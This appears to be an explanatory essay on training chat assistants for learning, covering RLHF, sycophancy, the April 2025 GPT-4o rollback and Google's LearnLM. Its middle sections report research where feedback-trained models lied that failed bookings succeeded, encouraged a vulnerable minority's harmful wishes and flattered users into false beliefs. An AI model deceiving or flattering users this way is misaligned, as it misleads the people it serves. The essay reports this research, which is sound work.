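# Training AI Assistants for Users' Learning Instead of Their Immediate Satisfaction

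## How chat assistants are trained, and what counts as learning

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that write by predicting which piece of text comes next. Companies then train these models to answer questions and follow instructions, and much of this training relies on people's judgements of which answers they prefer. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) cites studies in which up to 90 per cent of students turn to language models for everyday learning tasks. An answer that a student likes may still teach the student little, so some developers have tried pedagogical fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples, ratings or rewards that favour good teaching. Google did this with LearnLM, a version of its Gemini model.

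Take a pupil who has to solve 3x + 7 = 22. She has moved the 7 across without changing its sign, so her page reads 3x = 29, and the fraction that comes out looks odd to her. She asks the assistant for the solution. It could send back any of these:

- (a) The full solution. Subtract 7 from both sides to get 3x = 15, divide by 3, and x = 5.
- (b) Praise for the wrong attempt. She is nearly there, 3x = 29 is good work, and she only has to divide.
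- (c) A hint. The left side has a "+ 7" that she needs to undo.
- (d) A question about her own step. How did she get from 22 to 29?

Reply (b) is wrong about the mathematics. The other three contain no mistake, so a check for factual errors cannot choose between them.

### Training an assistant

In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the model is trained to predict text from a vast collection of documents. The resulting model is knowledgeable but not much use as an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows a pretrained model continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gives the right name, then continues with senators, calendar facts and scraps of web page. A model with further training answers the same words in two plain sentences.

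Supervised fine-tuning comes next. People write the kind of replies they want, or take good ones from an existing model, and the developer trains the model to predict those replies piece by piece. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the recipe that later assistants built on. It describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, for which OpenAI hired 40 contractors and used demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Because the model learns to imitate the demonstrations, the pupil will tend to get (a) if they answer homework questions with worked solutions, and will more often get (d) if they show a teacher asking about the working.

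A demonstration shows one good reply, but not which of two passable replies is better, and people find many of the qualities they care about, such as tone, easier to recognise than to describe. So developers also collect preference ratings. The contractors working for Ouyang and colleagues ranked replies to each of about 33,000 prompts.

Nobody could rate by hand every reply that a model writes during training, and a second model therefore stands in for the raters. This reward model takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number. In the usual version, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model, the numbers amount to a prediction about the rater. If reply A scores r_A and reply B scores r_B, then

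P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean the rater is equally likely to pick either answer, and a two-point lead for A means the rater should pick A about 88 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the rankings. The only human evidence in the formula is the rater's choice at the moment of rating. If raters like (a) better than (d), (a) gets the higher score, regardless of what the pupil can do next week.

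In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the assistant writes replies to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's replies to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred replies from a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. Ouyang and colleagues judged success mainly by asking labellers about the replies, so the 85 per cent figure is itself a measure of preference. They wrote that their procedure fits the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their own labellers and researchers. Labellers who had supplied no training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the result does not depend on the tastes of the original 40.

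Approval is a proxy here, a measurable quantity that developers train on in place of what they actually want. Lambert calls the reward signal in RLHF "at best a proxy objective" and describes the method as one of several stages in current practice. Another stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward depends on whether the model's answer passes a check, for example in mathematics. Companies also combine signals, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether ChatGPT's answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's published rules, and whether users like them, as factors in setting its rewards.

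That list does not include the user's own ability a week later. A verifiable reward may look closer to a school test, but it tests the assistant, so the answer x = 5 earns the reward whether or not the pupil could have found it. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on tutors built from language models, describes this as a conflict of goals, because a model trained to be correct will usually give the full answer, while a good tutor often holds it back.

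Developers and teachers can also change how a model behaves without changing its parameters, by writing a system instruction. This is text set before the conversation starts, and it takes precedence over what the user types later. *LearnLM* (Google's LearnLM Team, 2024) distinguishes hard constraints such as "do not reveal the answer" from soft ones such as "use a motivating tone". OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how the company wants its models to behave, has a similar scheme in which every instruction has an authority level. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level.

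The instruction "do not reveal the answer" rules out (a), even though the pupil asked for it. Whether the model complies depends on its training. The teachers and developers whom the LearnLM Team consulted wanted to be confident that a tutor would follow its instructions even if a student tried to get round them.

### Performance and learning

Suppose the assistant sends (a) and the pupil copies x = 5 into her exercise book. Her homework is now right, so a psychologist would say that her performance has improved, but would want more evidence before saying that she had learned anything.

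In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) reviewed decades of experiments on that distinction. They define performance as temporary fluctuations in behaviour or knowledge that are measurable during practice or immediately after it, and learning as a relatively permanent change that supports retention over time and transfer to new situations. For a pupil using an assistant, performance is how well she does now with whatever help is available, while learning is a lasting change in what she can do later without that help.

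Performance during practice and lasting learning can move in opposite directions. In an experiment by Rohrer and Taylor, described by Soderstrom and Bjork, people learned to find the volumes of four differently shaped objects. Some practiced one shape at a time, while others did the problems in mixed order. The first group solved more problems during practice, but the mixed group did better a week later.

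Experiments on guidance are closer to the case of an assistant that supplies the answer. In 1968, Baker had people practise following a target with a joystick, some of them with another person guiding their movements. The guided group did better in training and on tests soon afterwards. Six weeks later, the unguided group did better, and the guided group had retained no more than people who had only watched. Studies from the 1930s had found that guidance helped, but they had tested people after very short intervals.

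Something similar happens with text. Roediger and Karpicke gave people short passages on subjects such as the sun and sea otters, then had them either reread the passage or try to recall it, without feedback. Those who reread it did better on a test five minutes later, but those who had tried to recall it remembered more after two days and after a week.

Performance can also understate learning. Rats that wandered a maze for ten days without finding food made about as many errors as rats that never found any. Once the experimenters put food at the end, the first group's errors dropped almost at once to the level of rats that had found food there every day. The first group had been learning the maze all along, but their errors hadn't shown it.

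Most of the experiments in the review used hand movements, word lists or short texts, and the review predates chat assistants by several years, so it can't be used to estimate how much a pupil loses by taking (a). It does show that her learning can't be inferred from her performance, a mistake that is easier to make with a chat assistant than with most kinds of practice. A correct answer may be on the screen at the end of the chat because the assistant put it there. If the pupil types it herself, she may be repeating what she read a minute ago. Even if she can still produce x = 5 the next morning, she may have remembered the number and not the method.

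A test that separates these cases has to come later, without the assistant, and preferably use a different problem. If she can solve 5x + 4 = 39 on paper the following week, she has shown near transfer, which means solving a new problem that needs the same method as the one she practised. She might have managed it anyway, so her result still needs to be compared with what she could do beforehand or with the results of similar pupils who got other help.

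Adak and colleagues coded 88 studies of AI tutors and found that 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, while only 34 measured any later outcome for the learner or the task. Fewer still tested transfer or delayed retention. A claim that a tutor "works" therefore very often means that someone judged its replies to be good teaching.

### Two senses of engagement

The word "engagement" causes similar trouble because software companies and educational psychologists mean different things by it. Companies usually mean how often people open a product and how much time they spend in it. Such figures can influence which model the public gets. When OpenAI tests a candidate model on a small number of users, it looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between two replies, and "usage patterns".

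Psychologists use "engagement" to mean the mental effort a learner puts into explaining, generating or testing an idea. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) draws on Chi and Wylie's ICAP framework, which ranks four modes of engagement from highest to lowest: interactive, constructive, active and passive. The framework suggests that students learn more as they move from passively receiving material to producing ideas and working them out with someone else. Reading (a) is passive. Copying it out is active, but only barely. Answering (d) is constructive because the pupil has to put into words something the assistant has not given her, and it becomes interactive if the exchange continues from there.

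A pupil can easily use the product more, and so count as more engaged by the company's measure, while putting in less effort. One who pastes in twenty equations and gets twenty full solutions may spend an hour with the product and hardly think. Another, when the assistant asks one question about her own step, sees her mistake, closes the window and finishes the exercise on paper.

Higher engagement does not guarantee learning. Adak and colleagues mention a tutor by Schmucker and colleagues in which two AI agents run a lesson from an editable script. It produced stronger engagement than reading but no significant short-term advantage in learning.

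### The question and four answers to it

Ordinary training makes an assistant more likely to produce (a) and (b). Macina and colleagues give two reasons for (a). Questions in pretraining text are usually followed directly by answers. RLHF that scores one reply at a time then rewards immediate help and penalises a question like (d), whose value may appear only several turns later. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that training on preferences can lead to (b) by rewarding a smooth conversation over a needed correction. They add that (b) is hard to catch because a tutor that politely gives in can look much like one that is being kind.

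The next questions are whether training on good teaching produces a model that resists the pull towards (a) and (b), and whether the user learns more as a result. A judge who can recognise (b) can answer the first question from transcripts. Answering the second requires testing people later, without help. Teachers have long had to decide how much help to give, and a model that resists (a) and (b) could still give too little, since it might answer every request with (d) and leave a pupil who lacks the method stuck.

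The first of four competing positions, the one behind LearnLM, is that developers should train on teaching principles, using demonstrations and ratings that favour replies like (c) and (d) when they suit the lesson. Macina and colleagues would instead reward the tutor for measured learning, meaning how well a student does on a new problem without the tutor's help. Sceptics expect the model to learn to please any new judge, whether an expert rater, a reward model or a simulated student, and so to imitate good teaching without helping students learn. The fourth position is that users should choose, since they may have good reason to want (a). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) gives this position some support by including faithfulness to human intent among the company's five core values.

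## What goes wrong when a model is trained to please its users

Complaints about assistants trained on user approval often conflate three failures. An assistant may give an answer that the user would have been better off working out alone. It may be sycophantic, flattering or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Or it may keep people chatting after they have stopped getting anything from it.

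The replies to the pupil with 3x + 7 = 22 show how giving away the answer, flattering the user and prolonging use differ. Reply (a), the full solution, gives her the answer but does not flatter her, since its line 3x = 15 contradicts her own 3x = 29. Reply (b), the praise, flatters her but leaves her to do the dividing. Neither gives her much reason to keep using the assistant. An assistant built to prolong use might send (a), then offer a trick for solving such equations faster, and then another trick.

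The causes differ too. A model can write out a full solution for any user, but it can flatter only if the conversation shows something of what the user thinks or hopes to hear. A model usually learns to prolong use only if the company measures how much people use it, then trains on that data or uses it to choose between versions of the model.

Fixing one failure can also cause another. A complete answer may end the session, so a company that rewarded only time spent would have reason to train its model to give hints, whether or not they helped. *EduWild* (2026), a study of chatbots configured by teachers, describes "answer dumping", where the bot reveals the full solution before the student has tried the task. It also describes "over-scaffolding", where the bot keeps asking guiding questions when the student is clearly stuck. Its example is five hints in a row about a definition the student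 only needed to look up, which would count as success if the company measured only time spent.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described how it trained an update to GPT-4o too heavily on user approval. GPT-4o was then a model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI published a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days and a longer account on 2 May 2025.

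The update combined several changes that OpenAI intended to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. These clicks are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to click thumbs-up for replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

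In review, the new model did well on OpenAI's standard test prompts, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on live users, seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each candidate before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more worried about tone and style than about flattery. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, even though people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk for a while. The company weighed the testers' doubts against the good results and decided to launch.

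The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It later called the launch "the wrong call" and promised that concerns about a model's behaviour could block future releases even when A/B test results looked good.

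The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it counted thumbs-up clicks, among other things, and the update had trained the model on those clicks. Learning to get more of them had caused the problem, and it would also help the model do well in the test.

It is less clear how much of the change came from the clicks. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, had changed several things at once, and did not describe testing the new signal on its own. In its first statement, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That would help the pupil only if she could tell, a month later, which kind of help had taught her something.

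### What raters and users reward

Researchers had already found a similar bias in the paid ratings that companies use for RLHF. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a formula to predict the rater's choice from those features. It predicted 71.3 per cent of choices correctly on pairs outside the fitting data, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same ratings.

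Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was one of the best predictors of which reply a rater chose, but its effect was modest. No single feature changed the probability of a reply being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

A second experiment used 266 misconceptions to compare corrections with persuasive replies that agreed with the misconception. The reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45 per cent of the time. Human raters also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up, so their errors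 show that a well-written falsehood can fool raters, rather than that raters prefer replies that share their views.

A model usually has no information about a paid rater, but a user who clicks thumbs-up has just revealed in conversation what pleases them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested the consequences on users simulated by language models. Over repeated rounds, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, talked to these users and was then trained on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

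In one setting, simulated users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the assistant could see. The users disliked hearing about errors, and training soon produced a model that told them the booking had gone through. In another setting, which resembled therapy, only 2 per cent of users rewarded the assistant for encouraging a harmful wish, such as taking drugs. The trained model encouraged those users and kept giving the others sound advice.

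The usual remedies worked poorly. Williams and colleagues mixed safety data into the training, up to 75 per cent of the total, but this had little effect on the harmful behaviour. When they had another model veto bad conversations, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but began steering users away from making one. The manipulative models' scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change.

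The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would. It does show that a model may learn such behaviour even if only a small minority of users reward it, and that an average over all users can hide the harm. Similarly, a tutor trained on clicks could learn to give hints to pupils who reward hints and full solutions to everyone else.

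### What agreement does to people

The most careful evidence from real people concerns advice about personal conflicts. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 models took the user's side. Across 11,587 prompts, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 Reddit forum posts in which, according to the forum's readers, the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of these cases.

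Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested the effect of such replies. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with one of two versions of GPT-4o. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, hidden instructions told one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Afterwards, people who had talked to the approving version rated themselves 25 per cent higher on being in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants read a single reply about an imagined conflict.

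Participants also rated the replies of the assistant that had this effect on them 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality across the experiments, and those in the live chats rated their likelihood of returning with a similar question 13 per cent higher. Many described the assistant as fair or objective. People trusted a reply less when Cheng and colleagues told them it came from an AI and not from a person, but it swayed their judgement just as much.

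The experiments compared approval with disapproval, without a neutral version, so part of the preference may be a dislike of criticism. The preference might have been smaller if the disagreement had been tactful. No one had judged who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) addresses this problem with a test called SycoDrift, which labels each user's claim for validity, stakes and openness so that a grader can distinguish appropriate agreement from agreement with a claim that needed correcting.

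Cheng and colleagues measured their effects immediately after one conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people with weekly questionnaires and found the effect described in its title.

Conversations with serious potential for harm are rare in everyday use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for "disempowerment potential" in 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, using Claude to classify them. A conversation has this potential if it could distort the user's picture of reality, replace the user's moral judgement with the assistant's, or leave the assistant to decide personal matters such as what to write to a partner. The most common severe kind, potential for distorting reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, about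 one in 1,300. Around 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

The researchers studied users' opinions in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. This was not always true when harm had visibly followed. Conversations scored well below average when users had sent a message the assistant wrote for them and regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me", but still scored above average when users had come to believe something false.

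Users seem to give lower ratings when they notice that something has gone wrong, but it is hard for people to notice that their own beliefs are false. A pupil who wrongly thinks she understands a method is in much the same position. However, the ratings aren't enough to determine what users liked about these conversations, because users choose whether to rate, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker reply.

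A reward model trained for several qualities did better than the clicks would suggest. Sharma, McCain and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies to pick the best answer to each prompt. The replies it picked were disempowering about as often as the full set of replies. This roughly fits OpenAI's account of a primary reward that restrained sycophancy until other changes weakened it. But it also suggests that such restraint can be slight, since this reward model did not make disempowering replies less common.

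### Why time spent is a poor guide

Use is an even less direct signal than approval, because people often keep doing things they do not value. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl may be making the evening worse. Their mathematical model of post and video feeds assumes a company that wants its users to be happy but can see only how long they stay, so the result does not depend on the company being greedy.

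The user in the model has a reflective side, which judges what is worth the time, and an impulsive side, which reacts to whatever is on the screen. Four quantities describe a visit:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective side while it is still interested.
- W is what the same time would be worth elsewhere.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective side still wants another.
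- p is the probability that an item tempts the impulsive side to carry on regardless.

The reflective side stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. It would then like to leave, but the impulsive side continues for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these wastes time worth W. Adding the two phases gives:

expected use = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

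If the expected value would be negative, the reflective side does not open the product at all, and use is zero.

The company can measure use but not value. The numbers below are illustrative and keep v = 2 and W = 1 throughout.

| Version of the product | q | p | Expected use (items) | Expected value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interest lasts longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
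| Items are more tempting | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Items are as tempting as the user will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |

Longer-lasting interest and stronger temptation each raise use from 5 items to 8. Longer-lasting interest raises the value of the visit to 8, while stronger temptation cuts it to 2. An A/B test that counts items would not show this difference. A company that kept raising p would see use climb to 10, where the visit is worth nothing to the user. Any further increase in p would make the user quit.

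Temptation is not always harmful in this model, since content that tempts the impulsive side may also be better. If p rose from 0 to 0.5 and v rose from 2 to 2.4, use and value would both rise from 5 to 6. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that a company has to learn what kind of content it has before it can draw conclusions from longer visits.

Longer tests help only partly. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of industry experience, cites an experiment on the amount of advertising at the music service Pandora, where effects after a year could be more than double those after two months. A long enough test might detect the loss when a user quits, but not when a user at p = 0.75 keeps coming back for visits worth 2 that could be worth 5.

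A chat assistant differs from a feed because the user normally has to ask for each reply. There is also little direct evidence that assistants prolong unwanted use. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would return but did not track whether they did. The model also leaves out learning, because it assumes that each item provides its value when the user sees it and does not change the user. A pupil who has learned to solve equations needs less help with the next one, so a good lesson may reduce her use of the assistant. Reply (a) may also reduce it by finishing her homework in one exchange. A company that measured only time spent would have a reason to avoid both.

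### Why assistants hand over answers

Most of this evidence is about agreement, so it is of little help in judging worked solutions. Cheng and colleagues counted endorsements of people's actions. Sharma, McCain and colleagues deliberately left out the loss of skills that people do not need to see the world accurately and live by their values. Their example was someone with GPS who forgets how to navigate by the stars. A pupil who copied down (a) would probably not have shown up in their figures.

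Assistants nonetheless give away answers readily. *EduWild* cites a finding from MathDial, a collection of tutoring dialogues, that ChatGPT revealed the answer in 66 per cent of its turns as a tutor. In 96.7 per cent of dialogues in *Beyond Direct Answering* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with no special training for tutoring gave away the terms the student was meant to reach.

Chatbots can give more help than users ask for. *HelpCoach* (2026) presents a tool that encourages students to ask for a specific kind of help, such as an explanation of one idea. The chatbot usually covered what the students had asked for but often added more. It is hard to attribute the extra help to flattery, because the students had said what they wanted.

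Much of the habit can come from question-and-answer text in pretraining and from ratings of single replies. Demonstrations in which contractors answer questions directly can add to it. Someone paid to compare replies to 3x + 7 = 22 isn't preparing for an exam, and (d) gives them only a question to judge. They can prefer (a) even if they aren't swayed by flattery and don't like wasting time.

Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy comes from training on human preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a mechanism by which flaws in human feedback tilt the reward towards agreement, and reports that the size and direction of this tilt predict how the model's behaviour will change. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced sycophancy through every published checkpoint of fully open models and concluded that it arises mainly in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning.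 Older results conflict too. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Perez and colleagues found sycophancy in pretrained models in 2023, but a later check on OpenAI's pretrained models did not reproduce the result. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and that some forms of sycophancy then increased. These findings are compatible if sycophancy begins in the earlier stages of training and preference training can strengthen it.

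Answer-giving more plausibly has an early origin, because plain question-and-answer text already contains the whole pattern. If so, removing a reward for approval would do little for the pupil. The older GPT-4o that OpenAI restored was less sycophantic, but nothing in the rollback made it more likely to send her (c) or (d). Training on different demonstrations might help more. In *Beyond Direct Answering*, a model given supervised fine-tuning on dialogues with a questioning tutor gave away the target terms in 26.7 per cent of dialogues, before any reinforcement learning.

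## The case for training on teaching principles

Google's LearnLM team also tried to change an assistant's habits through the examples and ratings it learns from. In *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024) traced assistants' tendency to give answers to training that rewards a single helpful reply, as Macina and colleagues later did. On this view, a model that can solve 3x + 7 = 22 still has to learn how to teach a student to solve it.

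They attribute the slow progress of AI tutors to two difficulties: good teaching is hard to describe in words a model can follow, and researchers had no agreed way to measure whether a tutor was teaching well. The team therefore needed a description of good teaching that people could use to rate a conversation, and then a way to train a model on it.

### Five principles and how to check them

Jurenka and colleagues found no ready-made standard in educational research. One review they mention drew thirty separate principles of instruction from only nine sources. They combined published research with workshops for 60 learners and 34 educators in the UK, and settled on five principles. Teachers then helped them turn each principle into statements about a tutor's behaviour. These statements form a rubric, and in the later studies experts rated their agreement with each one on a seven-point scale.

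| Principle | What the tutor should do | One behaviour a rater can check |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage active learning | Have the learner discuss, practise and create instead of passively absorbing information | Does not give answers away too quickly |
| Manage cognitive load | Structure the material well and divide it into manageable pieces | Keeps replies to a suitable length for this student |
| Deepen metacognition | Help the learner think about her own thinking, so that her skills carry over to other situations | Guides the student to find her own mistakes |
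| Stimulate curiosity | Motivate the learner and build her confidence | Responds well if the student becomes frustrated |
| Adapt to the learner | Find out what she knows and wants, and plan a route from one to the other | Changes approach when the student is stuck |

By these standards, the pupil who wrote 3x = 29 should get (d), the question about her own step, and then (c), the hint, if she is still stuck. Reply (a), the full solution, scores poorly on active learning. Reply (b), the praise, might earn marks for encouragement but would lose marks for accuracy.

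The rubric also states that the tutor "does not withhold information unproductively", so a model that answered every request with a question would lose marks. To apply words such as "unproductively" and "too quickly", the expert has to work out from the conversation how much help the student needed, which is the hardest judgement in the rubric.

### Learning from examples alone

The team first tried prompting Gemini to teach well. This worked for simple requests, such as asking for the learner's school year and choosing suitable vocabulary. Most teaching was too subtle to describe in a prompt, and the results were inconsistent because prompts can only partly change the behavior a model learned in earlier training. In May 2024 the team presented LearnLM-Tutor, a version of Gemini 1.0 with additional supervised fine-tuning on tutoring conversations.

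Good conversations to imitate were scarce. The team paid human tutors and learners to chat by text, but their conversations wandered off topic and varied in quality. The tutors also did things that make little sense for an AI tutor, such as describing their own experiences. The team dropped this material after the second of five versions of the model.

Most of the later data was at least partly artificial. In some conversations, language models played both tutor and learner, and the tutor model received notes on what the learner model was doing, such as making a mistake. For other conversations, a model rewrote maths problems and their step-by-step solutions as dialogue. Teachers also wrote a few "golden conversations" that showed all the behaviours the team wanted. The golden conversations mostly taught style, such as when to pause, while the artificial ones helped more with finding and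 correcting mistakes.

The gains were modest. When teachers compared conversations side by side, they preferred LearnLM-Tutor to Gemini 1.0 on four of five broad questions and saw no difference in accuracy. Only two individual rubric statements showed a statistically significant difference, both about drawing the student into the conversation. Learners spent 45 minutes with one of the two tutors, and those who used LearnLM-Tutor gave it significantly higher ratings on one question out of seven, about their confidence in using what they had learnt. The comparison was demanding because Gemini 1.0 had a tutoring prompt written by outside specialists and had gone through RLHF, while the extra training for LearnLM-Tutor had no reinforcement learning stage.

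Imitation also taught the model habits that it applied in the wrong situations. Many of the training conversations contained warm responses to learners' questions, and the first version of the model praised harmful requests in 73 per cent of test cases, even when it then declined them. Filtering the data and adding safety examples reduced this to 2 per cent in the final version. LearnLM-Tutor tended to be better than Gemini 1.0 at pointing out mistakes but worse at recognising correct work. The team suspected that its efforts to reduce sycophancy had caused this.

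Earlier versions asked so many unnecessary questions that they slowed down and frustrated learners. After the team steered later versions away from this, experts rated them lower on not giving answers away too quickly. A single teaching style fixed in training was bound to give some learners too much help and others too little.

### Training a model to follow a teacher's instructions

By December 2024 the team had changed its approach. Schools, companies and Google's own product teams had told it they needed different and sometimes contradictory things from a tutor. *LearnLM* concludes that the ideal behaviour of an AI tutor is "prohibitively difficult to define" and best left to the teacher or developer. These groups most wanted a model that reliably followed their instructions. Fine-tuning a separate model for each product would have cost too much, and better base models would soon have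 overtaken the fine-tuned ones.

The team called its new method "pedagogical instruction following". It keeps the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF but changes the material for each:

1. For supervised fine-tuning, the team gives every tutoring conversation a different system instruction, which describes the teaching in that particular conversation.
2. For RLHF, raters see new conversations, again with a different instruction for each, and label the model's replies by how well they follow it. The reward model learns from these labels, so reinforcement learning favours replies that follow the instruction.

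The instructions have to be specific enough to help the model predict the tutor's replies. Suppose two training conversations both begin with "You are a helpful maths tutor", but the tutor gives a hint in one and writes out a full solution in the other. The instruction doesn't help the model predict which reply will come, so the model learns to ignore it. The team found that vague instructions were counterproductive for this reason. If one conversation instead begins with "give one hint at a time" and the other with "show a worked example, then set a similar problem", the model can use the instruction to predict the replies better.

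*LearnLM* reports that supervised fine-tuning improved the model's ability to follow such instructions "somewhat" and that reinforcement learning was significantly more effective, but it gives no figures for this. The team attributes the advantage to raters' judgements, which it says capture subtle differences in how a reply interprets an instruction over a long conversation.

For example, a teacher may have told the tutor not to reveal the answer, and after several turns the pupil has reached 3x = 15. The tutor could ask what she might do to both sides next, or it could tell her to work out 15 divided by 3. Neither reply states that x = 5, but the second leaves her only a trivial step. This is a form of answer leakage, which also includes giving the solution outright. Unlike a demonstration, a rating can penalize the reply that leaks the answer.

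The team had trained LearnLM-Tutor only after Gemini's own training was complete, but this time it mixed its tutoring data into each stage of Gemini's general training. Specific instructions made this possible by letting the model tell when to answer a question directly, as in ordinary conversations, and when to ask one back, as an assistant often does in tutoring conversations. Training on both kinds of conversation at once also kept the model from forgetting its other skills, such as reasoning and factual accuracy.

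This reward measures how well a reply follows its instruction, and only indirectly whether it teaches well. Raters should find it easier to agree on whether a tutor followed its instruction than on whether it taught well. Jurenka and colleagues had expected raters to disagree about good teaching, since several replies can be equally sound and it was unclear whether learners or teachers should judge.

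The quality of the teaching then depends on whoever writes the instruction. One of the team's own test scenarios, on blood clotting, tells the tutor to repeat key information "even if it feels redundant". But under the rubric, the tutor should avoid unnecessary repetition, so a model could lose marks for following its instruction.

### The 2024 evaluation

The team applied the method to Gemini 1.5 Pro and compared the resulting model, LearnLM, with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the original Gemini model. Newer models have since replaced all of them, so the results are useful as evidence about the method but not as a guide to current products.

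For the comparison, the team wrote 49 scenarios across school subjects. Each included a goal, a personality and an opening message for the learner, and a system instruction for the tutor. In one, a student on a beginners' programming course wants a quick fix for their code, which miscounts vowels and consonants. The team instructed the tutor to guide the student without supplying code, and threatened to fire it if it wrote too much or gave too much away.

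Experts with tutoring experience played the learners. Each went through a scenario twice, once with LearnLM and once with one of the other models, in random order and without knowing which was which. Other experts then read both transcripts, scored them against the rubric and said which tutor was better. The team collected 2,360 conversations and 10,192 expert assessments.

The experts who read the transcripts preferred LearnLM by 31 per cent over GPT-4o, 11 per cent over Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13 per cent over Gemini 1.5 Pro. These figures measure the average strength of preference on a seven-point scale, not the share of comparisons won. If 100 per cent means every expert chose "much better", "slightly better" is worth 33 per cent, and LearnLM's 13 per cent lead over Gemini 1.5 Pro is less than half of that.

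LearnLM's lead over Gemini 1.5 Pro is the most informative of the three because LearnLM is the same model with teaching data added to its training, while models from other companies differ from it in many other ways. LearnLM also had the highest average in every category of the rubric, with particularly large leads in active learning, metacognition and curiosity. All four models scored on the positive side of the scale in every category, so the experts did not regard the others as bad tutors when instructed to teach.

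### LearnLM inside Gemini

Google offered LearnLM to developers as an experimental model, but the team's larger aim was to improve Gemini. Some of the teaching data went into Gemini 2.0 in December 2024, and by May 2025 the team had added LearnLM's abilities to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. Google's *LearnLM outperformed other AI models in a recent technical study* uses "LearnLM" to mean a set of models and capabilities behind products such as Search, YouTube and Classroom. *The learner who does not learn* (2026), an audit of AI tutoring, chose the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview because the Gemini family incorporates LearnLM.

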